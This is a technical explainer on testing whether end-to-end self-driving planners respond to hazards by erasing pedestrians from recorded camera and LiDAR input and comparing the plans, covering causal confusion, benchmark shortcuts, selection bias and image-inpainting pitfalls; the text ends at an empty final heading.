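# Counterfactual input edits for testing whether driving planners respond to hazards

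## What the test asks and why benchmark scores do not answer it

Counterfactual input editing tests whether a self-driving car's planning software responds to a hazard on the road. A tester takes a recorded scene, removes a hazard from the camera image or adds one, and compares the paths the software plans before and after the edit. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 12 metres ahead. The software plans the next 2.5 seconds. At constant speed the car would cover 20 metres in that time and hit the pedestrian, but the planned path ends after 9 metres. That plan is safe, but the software may not have been responding to the pedestrian. It may plan short paths on every street of this sort, or the car may already have been slowing when the camera took the picture, and the software continued the slowing. In either case, it would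 plan the same 9-metre path if the road were empty.

### Learning to drive by imitation

This kind of software is called an end-to-end planner. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes in raw sensor data and outputs a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that training can adjust every part at once to improve the final plan. An older, modular system has separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their motion and planning, and each part passes finished results, such as boxes around cars, to the next. An end-to-end planner may still have a detection stage, but all its stages train together.

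The planner takes as input camera images, sometimes laser range measurements (lidar), a navigation command such as "left" or "straight", and the ego status, which is the speed, acceleration and recent motion of the car it drives (the ego vehicle). It outputs a plan, which is a sequence of future positions for that car.

Most planners learn by imitation. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record situations *s* and the action *a* that a human driver took in each. They then adjust the planner π to minimise the average loss ℓ(π(*s*), *a*), which measures how far the planner's action is from the human's. The loss does not account for the reason behind the action, so a planner that brakes whenever the human braked achieves a low loss regardless of what it used to predict the braking.

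### Open loop, closed loop and two benchmarks

In open-loop testing, researchers feed the planner a recorded drive and score its plans, but the car never follows them, so the next frame still depends on how the human driver moved. In closed-loop testing, usually in a simulator, the car follows the plan and the next input depends on where it went. Open-loop testing takes few resources and uses real images. But, as Chen and colleagues explain, the planner never has to recover from its own errors, and a plan can differ from the recording and still be good driving.

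The usual open-loop score is the displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached at the same moments. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by KE:SAI, a research group that organises driving challenges, gives an example in which the more dangerous plan has a much smaller error. The human drove at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h has an error of 18.75 metres, while a plan that keeps the speed and swerves 1.8 metres off the road has an error of 0.90 metres. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), researchers at Waymo, had already met this problem in practice. In *ChauffeurNet*, they compared a purely imitative version of their planner with one also trained to avoid collisions. The imitative version had the smaller error on 10,000 recorded examples, but in closed loop it hit a parked car in about half of the trials,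 compared with a tenth for the other version.

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) is one of two benchmarks that recur in this field. It contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, with data from six cameras, five radars and a lidar, and was released for work on object detection and tracking. Planning researchers later adopted it for open-loop tests, which they score by displacement error and collision rate.

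*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded motion. The score depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, but not on closeness to the human driver's path.

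### Causal confusion

An imitator can learn cues that accompany the expert's action instead of the causes of that action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, which show the view through the windscreen and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. For one network, the dashboard is masked. Both networks fit the recordings well. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The other fails to do so because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes.

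Recent events affect both the current sensor readings and the expert's current action, so a feature can predict that action without influencing it. The correlation also holds in held-out recordings of the same expert, so the test error stays low. It breaks once the network is driving and its own actions affect what the sensors record.

Extra input can make a network better at predicting an expert's actions but worse at the task itself. De Haan and colleagues displayed the expert's previous action as a small symbol on the screen of several Atari games. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted the expert's actions better than the network that didn't, but played worse. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a near-photorealistic video game, where a driving network received the car's past path as extra input. Its prediction score improved from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is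 better), but its average collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49, with a wide spread between runs.

Past motion is the most common source of this problem in driving. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network can learn to stop at a stop sign only when its recent motion already shows deceleration, so it will never stop when it drives by itself. To prevent this, they hid the past motion in half of their training examples. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats repeating the previous action as a distinct failure, the copycat problem. Researchers still disagree about what causes these failures. Some attribute them to covariate shift, meaning that the planner's own driving takes it into situations unlike the training data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) counts them as a persistent problem in imitation learning under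 either name, since no fix for one instance has carried over to another. The distinction matters little for testing, because under either explanation a planner can produce the right plan on a recorded frame without using the hazard in it.

### High scores from the car's own motion

A planner can use ego status instead of the brake light to predict braking. If the human driver began to brake before the frame being tested, the recorded speed and acceleration already reflect the reaction. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed how much this mattered on nuScenes in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*. Following earlier work on a similar model, they trained a small network, Ego-MLP, on only velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and the driving command, with no camera input. Its average displacement error was 0.35 metres. VAD and UniAD, two planners with full camera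 perception, had errors of 0.37 and 0.46 metres when they also received ego status, and 1.25 and 1.03 metres without it. Part of the reason is that 73.9 percent of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing the present motion is usually right.

Ego-MLP shows that a network can score well without camera input, but it doesn't show how VAD uses its cameras. Li and colleagues therefore also altered VAD's inputs. When they replaced the camera images with blank ones, VAD's object detection failed completely, but its displacement error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images and halved the speed input, the error rose to 3.19 metres, and with the speed input set to zero it reached 6.16 metres.

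A planner given half the true speed should plan a shorter path, so a large change there is not in itself a fault. Camera input also had some benefits that displacement error did not measure, since VAD's collision rate rose from 0.33 to 0.54 percent with blank images. Li and colleagues also introduced a score for hitting the edge of the road, on which Ego-MLP did worse (2.93 percent) than both camera planners, VAD (2.47) and UniAD (1.59). The finding is mainly about the benchmark, whose leading score hardly depended on whether the planner had usable camera images.

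### What later benchmarks changed

NAVSIM was partly a response to this weakness. Dauner and colleagues discarded every scene in which a car that held its speed and heading scored above 0.8. Filtering lowered that rule's score from 79 percent to 22, while the human driver's rose from 91 to 95. On the filtered data, a network given only ego status scored 65.6, well below the camera planners at about 84.

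They also replaced displacement error with a score of this form:

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is progress as a share of what a rule-based reference planner achieves safely, TTC is 1 if the car keeps a minimum time to collision, and C is comfort. The formula penalizes crashes far better than displacement error does. But a plan that covers half the reference distance and has no other fault still scores 9.5/12, or 0.79. A planner that always plans short paths loses part of its EP score and keeps its other scores, whether or not anyone is on the road.

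The best planners now score above 90, and *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes the original test set as largely saturated. A planner can score above 90 without seeing the current scene. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took DrivoR, a camera planner that scores 93.7, and replaced its view of the scene with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. These features include the road layout and roughly how busy the place is, but nothing about who is there now. After some retraining, this planner scored 91.1. With neither cameras nor stored features, DrivoR scored 72.9.

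The memory planner avoided most collisions. Löwens and colleagues trace this to ego status and to slower driving where traffic is usually dense. In most of the cases they inspected where the planner stopped at a crosswalk or a red light, the car was already braking when the test began. They found similar results on NAVSIM's second version, which adds rendered views from shifted positions and lets the other traffic react. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a separate problem with that version in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*. In one software configuration, a numerical fault ranks planners blind to other road users above the human driver. The memory planner's score dropped far more on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, two closed-loop benchmarks, so not every benchmark has this weakness.

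DrivoR would score nearly the same if it ignored traffic, though none of this shows that it does. A planner that ignores traffic is less likely to score well in closed-loop tests, but those scores also record outcomes, and a simulated car can avoid hitting a pedestrian just because it was slow. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nuScenes directly by erasing the pedestrian from the input of six released planners. The displacement error changed by at most 0.07 metres, and the planners' benchmark ranks were poor guides to their behaviour near pedestrians.

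### One difference in the input

The paired test changes the suspected cause and compares the resulting plans instead of relying on the score. The tester runs the planner on the camera frame *f* and the ego status *v*, then again on (*f′*, *v*), where *f′* is the same frame without the pedestrian. The second result is called the blind plan. The planner's weights, the ego status, the navigation command and, where the planner uses random numbers, the random seed all stay the same, so any difference between the two plans comes from the edit. De Haan and colleagues describe the same operation for the brake light, where switching the light on or off by hand does not change the expert's braking.

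Recorded frames that contain pedestrians differ from frames that don't in street, speed and traffic, and human drivers slow down near crossings even when nobody is there. Comparing the two kinds of frames is therefore much easier than editing them, but can't isolate the planner's response to a pedestrian. Checking that the planner's own detector found the pedestrian is also not enough, because a planner can detect an object and still drive into it. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports a simulated scene in which UniAD's learned planner keeps going and hits an obstacle after four seconds. Across the benchmark, nine of sixteen textbook planning methods drove better than UniAD's planner using the output of the same perception system.

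Because the test holds the ego status fixed, the plans for the original and edited images may both stop short if the recorded car was already braking hard. The tester will then find no response to the pedestrian. That result is correct for this frame, since the image added nothing to what the speed already implied, but it doesn't show what the planner would have done a second earlier.

If the earlier plan ends after 9 metres because the planner is avoiding the hazard, the blind plan should be longer, perhaps the full 20 metres. If the planner has a habit of planning short paths, the blind plan will also end at about 9 metres. Yang and colleagues attribute one planner's good record near pedestrians to this habit, since its plans covered about half the distance the human driver did.

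A difference between the two plans shows avoidance only if the hazard caused it and it makes the plan safer. The edit itself can cause a difference, because deleting a person means repainting part of the image, and some planners shift their plans after almost any change to the picture. Testers measure this effect with control edits, which alter something that should not affect the correct plan, such as the lighting. Deleting the pedestrian has to change the plan more than these control edits do. Chance can also cause a difference, because some planners generate their plans partly at random, so two runs on an identical input differ and one may happen to stop short. Repeated runs with different seeds give the size of this variation, called the noise floor. Even a change that the pedestrian caused is not avoidance if, for example, it moves the plan two metres towards them.

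### Earlier deletion tests

Bansal and colleagues ran this kind of test, which they called input ablation, on ChauffeurNet in 2018, before the present generation of planners. ChauffeurNet's input is a top-down drawing of the road from a separate perception system, not camera images. Other vehicles appear as boxes, so the researchers could delete a vehicle by leaving out its box. In simulation, they compared 20 scenarios with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the planner behaved correctly in all of them. Forty scenarios is a small sample, but the comparison was unusually clean because leaving out a box creates no image artifact that the planner might react to instead.

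Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, applied deletion to camera images for a different purpose, to find which object had made a human driver stop. As a stand-in for the driver, they used a learned model that takes a video and outputs a confidence for "go" and for "stop". They masked each vehicle and pedestrian in turn and identified the cause of the stop as the one whose removal most raised the confidence in "go". In their opening example, the model's output changes from "stop" to "go" when the pedestrian is removed. Unlike a released planner, this model was trained on masked images. In training examples where the human driver had kept going, they masked one object at random and kept "go" as the label, reasoning that removing an object that had not stopped the driver could not make the driver stop.

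They did not do the reverse for frames in which the driver had stopped, because a car waiting behind another at a red light should still wait if the car in front is removed. For the same reason, an unchanged plan after a deletion counts against a planner under test only if the planner should have driven on without the hazard.

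## Choosing scenes in which a reaction is needed

Few recorded frames require a reaction. According to *NAVSIM*, the car is standing still or going straight at a nearly constant speed in most human driving. NAVSIM's filter removes the easiest frames but leaves many in which the car moves slowly or not at all. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,453 frames with a speed below 3 metres per second among the 12,146 in NAVSIM's test set.

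Slow frames are a particular problem for pedestrian tests, because a pedestrian in front of a car is often there because the car has stopped for them. Staying stopped is safe when the pedestrian is present and at worst slow when the pedestrian has been removed, so identical plans for the two versions are not evidence of a fault. Pedestrians on the pavement are no more useful, because a car that keeps to its lane will pass them safely. For this reason, *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark of hazards edited into real scenes, defines its cases by the hazard's position and its conflict with the car's path rather than by the type of object.

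Crowded frames do not make better test scenes. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) took the frame with the most objects from each nuScenes drive, kept 210 of these frames, and removed the objects one at a time. The number of objects in a frame was almost unrelated to how far the most influential removal moved the plan (rank correlation 0.11). Li and colleagues (2020) ran their deletion test on frames in which the human driver stopped. Something in these frames probably required a stop, but the car's speed is also more likely to reflect the driver's reaction already.

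### Using the blind plan to decide

Yang and colleagues decide with the blind plan. If that plan would take the car too close to where the pedestrian actually went, the planner needed to react to the pedestrian. They compute the clearance at each moment *t* as

c(t) = |X(t) − P(t)| − 1.0 m − 0.4 m

where X(t) is the car's planned position and P(t) the pedestrian's recorded position. The 1.0 metre is half the car's width, and the 0.4 metres is the radius of a standing adult. A case needs a reaction if the clearance falls below 1 metre at any point in the 2.5-second plan, which they check every tenth of a second. Since both positions belong to the same moment, a pedestrian who has left the lane before the car arrives does not count.

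The formula treats the car as a disc, which works for a car passing beside someone but ignores its length of about 4 metres. If the plan traces the car's centre, the bumper reaches a pedestrian directly ahead when the calculated clearance is still about 1 metre. The real margin in head-on cases is therefore much smaller than the calculated one.

The cases that the rule selects also depend on the planner. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, a blind plan of 20 metres runs through the pedestrian, so the case counts. A blind plan of 9 metres ends 3 metres short, leaving a clearance of 1.6 metres, so the case is excluded. A planner that plans short paths will therefore produce few cases, and a comparison of two planners will partly reflect differences in the frames selected for each.

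### Replaying a frame at a higher speed

Yang and colleagues applied the rule to 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. With six planners, that gives 1,476 cases. The car was stationary in most of the scenes, and only 53 cases, about nine per planner, needed a reaction.

To get more cases that need a reaction, Yang and colleagues ran every scene again with the input speed set to 4 and then to 8 metres per second. The images stayed the same, but a planner that expects a clear road should now plan a path long enough to reach the pedestrian. This raised the number of cases needing a reaction to 787 out of 4,428, or between 11 and 30 percent for each planner. The 787 cases are not independent, because one scene can appear up to 18 times (six planners at three speeds). The exact choice of speeds seems to matter little, since the two planner rankings they checked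 stayed the same when they added 2 and 6 metres per second.

The drawback is that the edited speed is inconsistent with the rest of the input. AutoVLA, one of the six planners, receives four successive frames from each of three cameras. If the car was stationary, those frames show no forward motion while the speed input is 8 metres per second. The recorded motion history is also inconsistent with the new speed unless the tester rewrites it. And the pedestrian was recorded walking in front of a stationary car, but might have waited for a moving one.

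Both plans in a pair receive the same false speed, so the contradiction can't create a difference between them by itself, but it could hide one if the planner uses the images differently when they conflict with the speed. Planners can behave strangely at false speeds. In the ego-status study by Li and colleagues, VAD produced wildly impractical paths when its speed was set to 100 metres per second, which is far outside normal city driving. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a different planner at more moderate speeds, fixing the speed input at 0 and then at 10 metres per second. The car crept forward at 0 and accelerated at 10, but it still steered around obstacles. In Yang and colleagues' data, the rate of genuine avoidance was 1.9 percent with or without the replayed cases, but at the recorded speed this means one case out of 53, which is too few to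 rule out a distortion.

Theodoridis and colleagues used a cleaner version of the replay in one of their experiments. They found 308 NAVSIM frames in which a slow or stationary car had a real, nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead in its lane, with no other road user in between. They changed the speed input so that the car would reach that vehicle in 0.5 to 2 seconds, set the acceleration to zero, and redrew the car's past path to match. They tested only planners that see a single current frame, so no earlier image could contradict the new speed. The drawback is that this excludes every planner that uses several frames over time, including AutoVLA.

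### Grading the danger

The clearance rule gives only a yes or a no, and the answer depends on the planner. To grade how urgent a case is, Yang and colleagues use two formulas that depend only on the car's speed *v* and the distance *d* to the pedestrian:

required deceleration = v² / (2 · max(d − 2, 0.5))

time to collision = (d − 2) / v

The first follows from the stopping distance. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* travels v²/(2a) before it stops, and the formula gives the braking rate needed to stop 2 metres short of *d*. The minimum of 0.5 keeps the result finite when the pedestrian is very close.

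For a car at 8 metres per second and a pedestrian at 12 metres, the required deceleration is 64 / (2 · 10) = 3.2 m/s², and the time to collision is 10 / 8 = 1.25 seconds. At 4 metres per second, the required deceleration is 0.8 m/s² and the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. Halving the speed doubles the time to collision but cuts the required deceleration to a quarter, so the two measures can rank cases differently.

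If the pedestrian is 6 metres away and the car is travelling at 8 metres per second, the required deceleration is 8 m/s². Theodoridis and colleagues take this as the most a passenger car can achieve on a dry road. If a scene requires more, braking alone can't prevent the collision, so colliding doesn't in itself make a plan a failure, but not slowing down at all does.

A tester can use these grades to check whether a planner's response grows with the danger and to compare different planners on the same scale. But neither formula accounts for whether the pedestrian is in the car's path. Someone on the pavement 12 metres away gets the same 3.2 m/s² as someone in the lane, so the grades make sense only for cases that have already passed the clearance rule.

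In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine both considerations in one score. They take the larger of the object's overlap with the car's driving corridor and an urgency value that rises as the time to collision falls, then weight it by the object's type and the confidence of the detection. But they compute the score from the planner's own detections, so a pedestrian the planner fails to detect gets no score. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using recorded annotations.

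### Matched scenes that need no reaction

A planner could do well on the dangerous scenes by braking whenever a person is visible anywhere, so the tester also needs scenes where removing the pedestrian would not change the correct plan. These must otherwise resemble the dangerous scenes, or a difference in the planner's behaviour could come from the street or the distance to the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues used nuScenes frames to compare pedestrians 5 to 12 metres ahead, in the car's corridor or within 1 metre of it, with counterparts off the road. The scenes that need no reaction are not enough alone either, because a planner that ignores pedestrians entirely will do perfectly on them.

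*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark built in the driving simulator CARLA, has several scenes of this kind. One has a crowd standing on the pavement, another has objects near the road that the car can pass without leaving its lane, and a third has a picture of a walking child on an advertisement or a bus stop. The benchmark includes the crowd because CARLA normally shows pedestrians only when they matter to the scenario, so a planner trained in it may learn to react strongly to any pedestrian.

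Theodoridis and colleagues matched their scenes more closely when they trained a planner to brake for objects inserted into its path. For each image with an object in the path, they made another with the same object 4 metres to the side. Without these second images, the planner might have learned to brake for traces of the editing.

Whether a scene needs a reaction is not always clear. Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, asked drivers to mark the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for in 409 simulated driving videos. The researchers scored each object by how far its removal moved a planner's path. These scores agreed poorly with the drivers' choices (average precision 0.466, where 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.710 when the researchers also checked whether a collision would follow if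 a vehicle suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes. Some of the disagreement may come from the planner they used, but drivers clearly watch for things that might become hazards. A child at the kerb can justify slowing down even if the blind plan passes with 1.5 metres to spare. It is therefore safer to choose no-reaction scenes in which the pedestrian is well beyond the 1-metre limit.

### Redundant cues

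If the pedestrian is crossing while the car faces a red light, the car should stop with or without them. A planner that uses both cues and one that obeys the light but ignores pedestrians will both plan to stop in either case, so removing the pedestrian doesn't distinguish them. Panda and colleagues describe this problem as a basic limit of removing one object at a time, using a similar scene with a person on a crosswalk and two red lights.

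They also found that the ranking of objects by influence was unstable. Across three random seeds, only 39.7 percent of the objects ranked in the top three stayed there. They take this as a sign that the planner, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, rarely relies on a single object, although random variation in its plans would also change the ranking.

Scenes with a single decisive object may be uncommon. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, wanted to remove the object that a planner named as the reason for its manoeuvre. They found that most samples in DriveLM, a dataset of questions and answers about driving scenes, had no such single removable object, so they had to use another dataset. Even there, the relevant object could differ between planners for the same scene.

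The clearance rule excludes the clearest cases of redundancy. If the planner stops for the red light, its blind plan never reaches the pedestrian, so the case doesn't count as needing a reaction. But the rule doesn't exclude every case of partial redundancy. If a slow car is driving beyond the pedestrian, the blind plan may brake gently for that car and still come within 1 metre of the pedestrian. The pedestrian then causes less extra braking than on an open road, so the planner's response looks weaker than it is.

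A tester who wants to use the red-light scene can also turn the light green or remove it, then compare the plan with only the pedestrian to the plan with neither the pedestrian nor the red light. The image with neither cue needs two edits, so more of its background is repainted, which could affect the plan.

### A trap in selecting by the blind plan

Selecting cases by the blind plan creates a bias if the plans are partly random. Imagine a planner that ignores its cameras. On each run it produces a long path that hits the pedestrian with probability 0.3, and a short, safe one with probability 0.7. Running it independently on the original and edited images of 100 scenes gives, on average, these results:

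| | Original plan safe | Original plan hits |
|---|---|---|
| Blind plan safe | 49 | 21 |
| Blind plan hits | 21 | 9 |

The pedestrian has no effect, and the table is symmetrical. The clearance rule keeps only the bottom row, the 30 cases in which the blind plan collides. The original plan is safe in 21 of them, so seeing the pedestrian appears to have prevented 70 percent of the collisions. The rule discards the top row, which contains the 21 cases in which the blind plan is safe and the original plan collides. This is regression to the mean, because the tester has picked blind plans that happened to be bad, and an independent second draw will usually be better.

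The random variation can be large. When Theodoridis and colleagues changed only the random noise from which Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 generate a path, the plans moved by about 0.7 metres on average.

One safeguard is to use the same random seed for both runs. The imaginary planner then produces the same path twice, and all 30 selected cases show no difference. Yang and colleagues did this for DiffusionDrive, which generates its plans from random noise, and Theodoridis and colleagues did it for every planner they tested. A shared seed may not be enough for a planner that is very sensitive to small input changes. If a planner writes out its reasoning before it plans, a slight change in the image can alter one word and everything that follows, so the edit acts like a new random draw even with the same seed.

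As a second safeguard, the tester can use one blind plan to decide which cases need a reaction, then discard it and compare the original plan with a new blind plan made with a different seed. For the imaginary planner, the new blind plan is also safe in about 21 of the 30 cases, so the apparent benefit disappears. If the planner has no seed, the tester can remove the pedestrian again and fill in the background differently.

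Guo and colleagues had a related problem when testing a method that suppresses irrelevant objects inside a planner. They first planned to check it by deleting objects that their relevance score marked as irrelevant. But the method used the same score to decide what to suppress, so it had already removed those objects and got a perfect result on every planner, whether or not the score was right. They replaced the check with ones that select objects without using the score.

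Selecting scenes by the blind plan makes planners look more responsive than they are, so this bias can't explain why Yang and colleagues found so little avoidance.

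## Removing the hazard from the input and checking that it is gone

To get a blind plan, the tester has to delete the hazard from everything the planner reads. If part of the hazard survives, such as a pedestrian's legs or shadow, the planner may respond to it. The plans with and without the pedestrian will then be alike, and a planner that reacts to pedestrians will seem to ignore them. If the edit adds something new, such as a smear on the road, the planner may respond to the smear, and the difference between the plans will look like a reaction to the pedestrian even if the planner ignores pedestrians.

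### Finding the hazard's pixels

Yang and colleagues take the dataset's annotated 3D box around the pedestrian and project it into the camera image. The dataset also has 2D boxes, but these are hard to match to the right person when pedestrians are close together and partly hidden, and a wrong match removes a bystander from the image while leaving the hazard in place.

Manalu and colleagues needed another method because they wanted to remove whatever object the planner named in its written reasons. They reduced each reason to a short phrase, checked that it referred to a single physical object, and gave the phrase to a detector that accepts text prompts. But a phrase like "the pedestrian" can match five people in a busy street. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026), a study of AI models that watch dashcam video for danger, guards against this ambiguity by choosing the target twice.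 A fixed rule picks a road user from the accident description and the annotated boxes. A separate AI model, which does not see the rule's choice, picks the road user that caused the accident. Vasileva keeps only the clips where the two choices agree.

A box also contains background, so the next step is to outline the object. Yang and colleagues use Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and prompt it with both the box and the pedestrian's torso, because with the box alone it could outline a parked car behind the person instead. They cut off whatever falls outside the box and then enlarge the outline by 9 pixels. Pixels at a person's edge blend with the background, so a tight outline leaves a thin, person-shaped rim. Too much enlargement deletes more of the real scene, perhaps including somebody standing next to the target. An umbrella or pushchair that sticks out well beyond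 the annotated box will remain in the edited image.

### Filling the hole

The easiest way to remove an object from an image is to cover it with a black rectangle or blur it. Panda and colleagues used neither method because such images are rare or absent in the planner's training data, so its response to the missing object would be mixed with its response to an unfamiliar kind of image. A black rectangle in the lane may also resemble an obstacle, and blurring a pedestrian leaves a pedestrian-sized patch in the same place. Li and colleagues solved this in their 2020 study by training their model on masked images, but someone testing a released planner can't retrain it. Panda and colleagues therefore used Google's Gemini to fill in a plausible background.

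Most recent fill-in models are diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. In *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose diffusion models often put a new object into the hole, which in a street scene could be another pedestrian.

Diffusion models can also change the rest of the picture. If the model starts from pure noise, the object disappears completely, but the colours of the whole image may shift. This shift is in effect a second edit, and the planner may respond to it. Starting from slightly less than pure noise keeps the colours the same, but the object may partly remain.

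Zhao and colleagues' own model, ObjectClear, uses full noise inside the hole and slightly less elsewhere, then blends the original picture back in outside the edited area. They tested it on 163 photographs, each paired with a real photograph without the object. Blending raised the background's similarity to the real photograph from 28.8 to 35.5 decibels, cutting the squared error to roughly a fifth of its previous value.

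Manalu and colleagues compared ObjectClear with two other methods on driving images. Five annotators rated edited frames from 1 to 5, first seeing the edited frame alone and then next to the original. The sample covered different cameras and object sizes.

| What annotators rated | ObjectClear | RORem | DiffuEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism of the edited frame alone | 4.45 | 3.40 | 3.19 |
| Removal of the object and quality of the fill | 4.64 | 3.65 | 3.24 |
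| Removal of shadows, reflections and glare | 4.67 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| Preservation of the rest of the picture | 4.70 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Mean | 4.61 | 3.65 | 3.40 |

ObjectClear's lead over RORem is widest for shadows and similar effects (1.23 points) and narrowest for preserving the rest of the picture (0.58). The comparison may be a little unfair to DiffuEraser, a video method designed to keep the fill stable from one frame to the next, because none of the four questions covers stability. ObjectClear fills each frame separately, so the invented road surface could flicker, and a planner that reads several frames could respond to the flicker. The ratings also cover only what people notice. The comparison did not include LaMa, the older network that Yang and colleagues used.

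Even a fill that looks perfect can leave a trace. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) warns that diffusion edits may alter low-level image statistics, such as fine grain, which a neural network might detect even if a person doesn't. Panda and colleagues looked for a trace inside Alpamayo 1 by comparing how its vision encoder, the part that first processes the image, represented the same patch before and after the edit. They report negative differences of around 10⁻⁷ in magnitude and conclude that the filled region is more self-consistent than the original. This is weak evidence because their measure of difference, one minus the cosine similarity, can't be negative, and 10⁻⁷ is about the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

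A more direct check is to repeat the removals with a different fill-in model. If a planner's response to a missing pedestrian depends on which model filled in the road, the missing pedestrian is not the only cause. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which uses object removal to study how AI models describe pictures, ran this check on all its images. The main findings held, although the second model was of an older type and sometimes left visible artifacts.

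### Shadows, reflections and glare

An object affects more of the picture than the pixels it covers. *EffectLearner* (2026), a method for removing objects from video, looks for shadows, reflections, light the object emits or blocks, distortion through transparent material, duplicates in mirrors and glass, and physical traces such as splashes or dust. Any of these can reveal a hazard on the road. In low sun, a pedestrian's shadow may stretch across the lane and take up more of the image than the pedestrian does.

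An edit to a night scene can remove a car but leave its light behind. Manalu and colleagues describe edits in which the red glare of the tail lights was still visible after the car was gone. A planner that brakes for the glare will brake in both the original and the edited version, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the planner did not respond to the car.

Ordinary fill-in methods leave these effects behind because the outline covers only the object. *DORS* (2026), a removal method built for crowded scenes, still leaves shadows, reflections and local changes in lighting. ObjectClear learned to remove them from 2,715 pairs of photographs. A fixed camera photographed each scene before and after someone removed an object. The pixels that differ show where the object and its effects were, so the model can learn to find the shadow when the user outlines only the object. Zhao and colleagues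 added 10,000 composite images made from the same objects.

With another fill-in method, the tester can extend the outline by hand to cover the shadow. On the photographs in Zhao and colleagues' own collection, extending the outline raised RORem's similarity to the true empty scene from 24.5 to 27.2 decibels. ObjectClear reached 33.0 decibels with only the object outlined.

Other road users also react to the hazard, and their reactions remain in the image after it is removed. *VOID* (2026), another video-removal method, is meant to undo such interactions, so that objects the removed one had pushed or struck behave as if it had never been there. In traffic, a car ahead may have stopped for the pedestrian. Its brake lights are still on after the pedestrian is deleted, so the planner still has a good reason to slow down. Changing that car as well would be a second intervention, so it is simpler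 to avoid these frames.

### LiDAR, other cameras and earlier frames

DiffusionDriveV2, one of the six planners that Yang and colleagues tested, reads LiDAR as well as camera images. If they edited only the images, the LiDAR data would still show a solid object 12 metres ahead, so they also delete every LiDAR point inside the pedestrian's 3D box. Without the pedestrian, the laser beams that hit them would have returned points from the road or a wall behind. The edited scan has no points there, and a planner could respond to the gap.

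Planners with several cameras raise a similar problem, because a pedestrian near the edge of the front view often appears in a side view too. Yang and colleagues edit only the front camera's image and keep only frames in which the pedestrian appears in no other view. This avoids contradictory images but restricts the test mostly to people well inside the front view. The filter probably removes some of the most important cases, because a pedestrian close to the car and about to step off the kerb is more likely to appear in two views.

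Panda and colleagues instead blanked every camera except the front one and gave Alpamayo 1 a single still image. No other view can then conflict with the edit, but the planner gets far less input than normal. Freezing the input can also change the plan. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) fed one repeated frame to VaVAM, a planner that works from video. Its paths became too short to reach the obstacle, so it would seem safe with or without the hazard.

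The thorough solution is to remove the hazard from every view and every frame. A pedestrian crossing between views can appear in nearly all of AutoVLA's twelve input images. Manalu and colleagues ran the text-prompted detector in each camera that saw the object, on the first frame where it was visible. A video segmentation model then tracked the outline through the remaining frames, and people corrected the results by hand. Removing 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5 took 1,332 outlines, more than eight per object, and removing 104 for AutoVLA took 511.

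A tester can avoid image editing by rendering the scene twice. Cercola and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to place stationary obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead of the car, then rendered the same moment without them. The car's motion, the four camera views and the past frames match, and the shadow disappears along with the object. However, the images are synthetic, so the result may not carry over to real streets.

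Reconstruction lies between these approaches. *AETHER* (2026), a testbed for driving planners, reconstructs recorded nuScenes drives from six cameras and LiDAR, with the background, vehicles and people as separate parts. In principle, a tester could remove one person and render all the sensors again. The versions with and without the person should both be renderings, because a rendering differs from a real photograph in ways unrelated to the person. Yang and colleagues plan to record the same scene from their own vehicle with and without a pedestrian.

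### Checking the result

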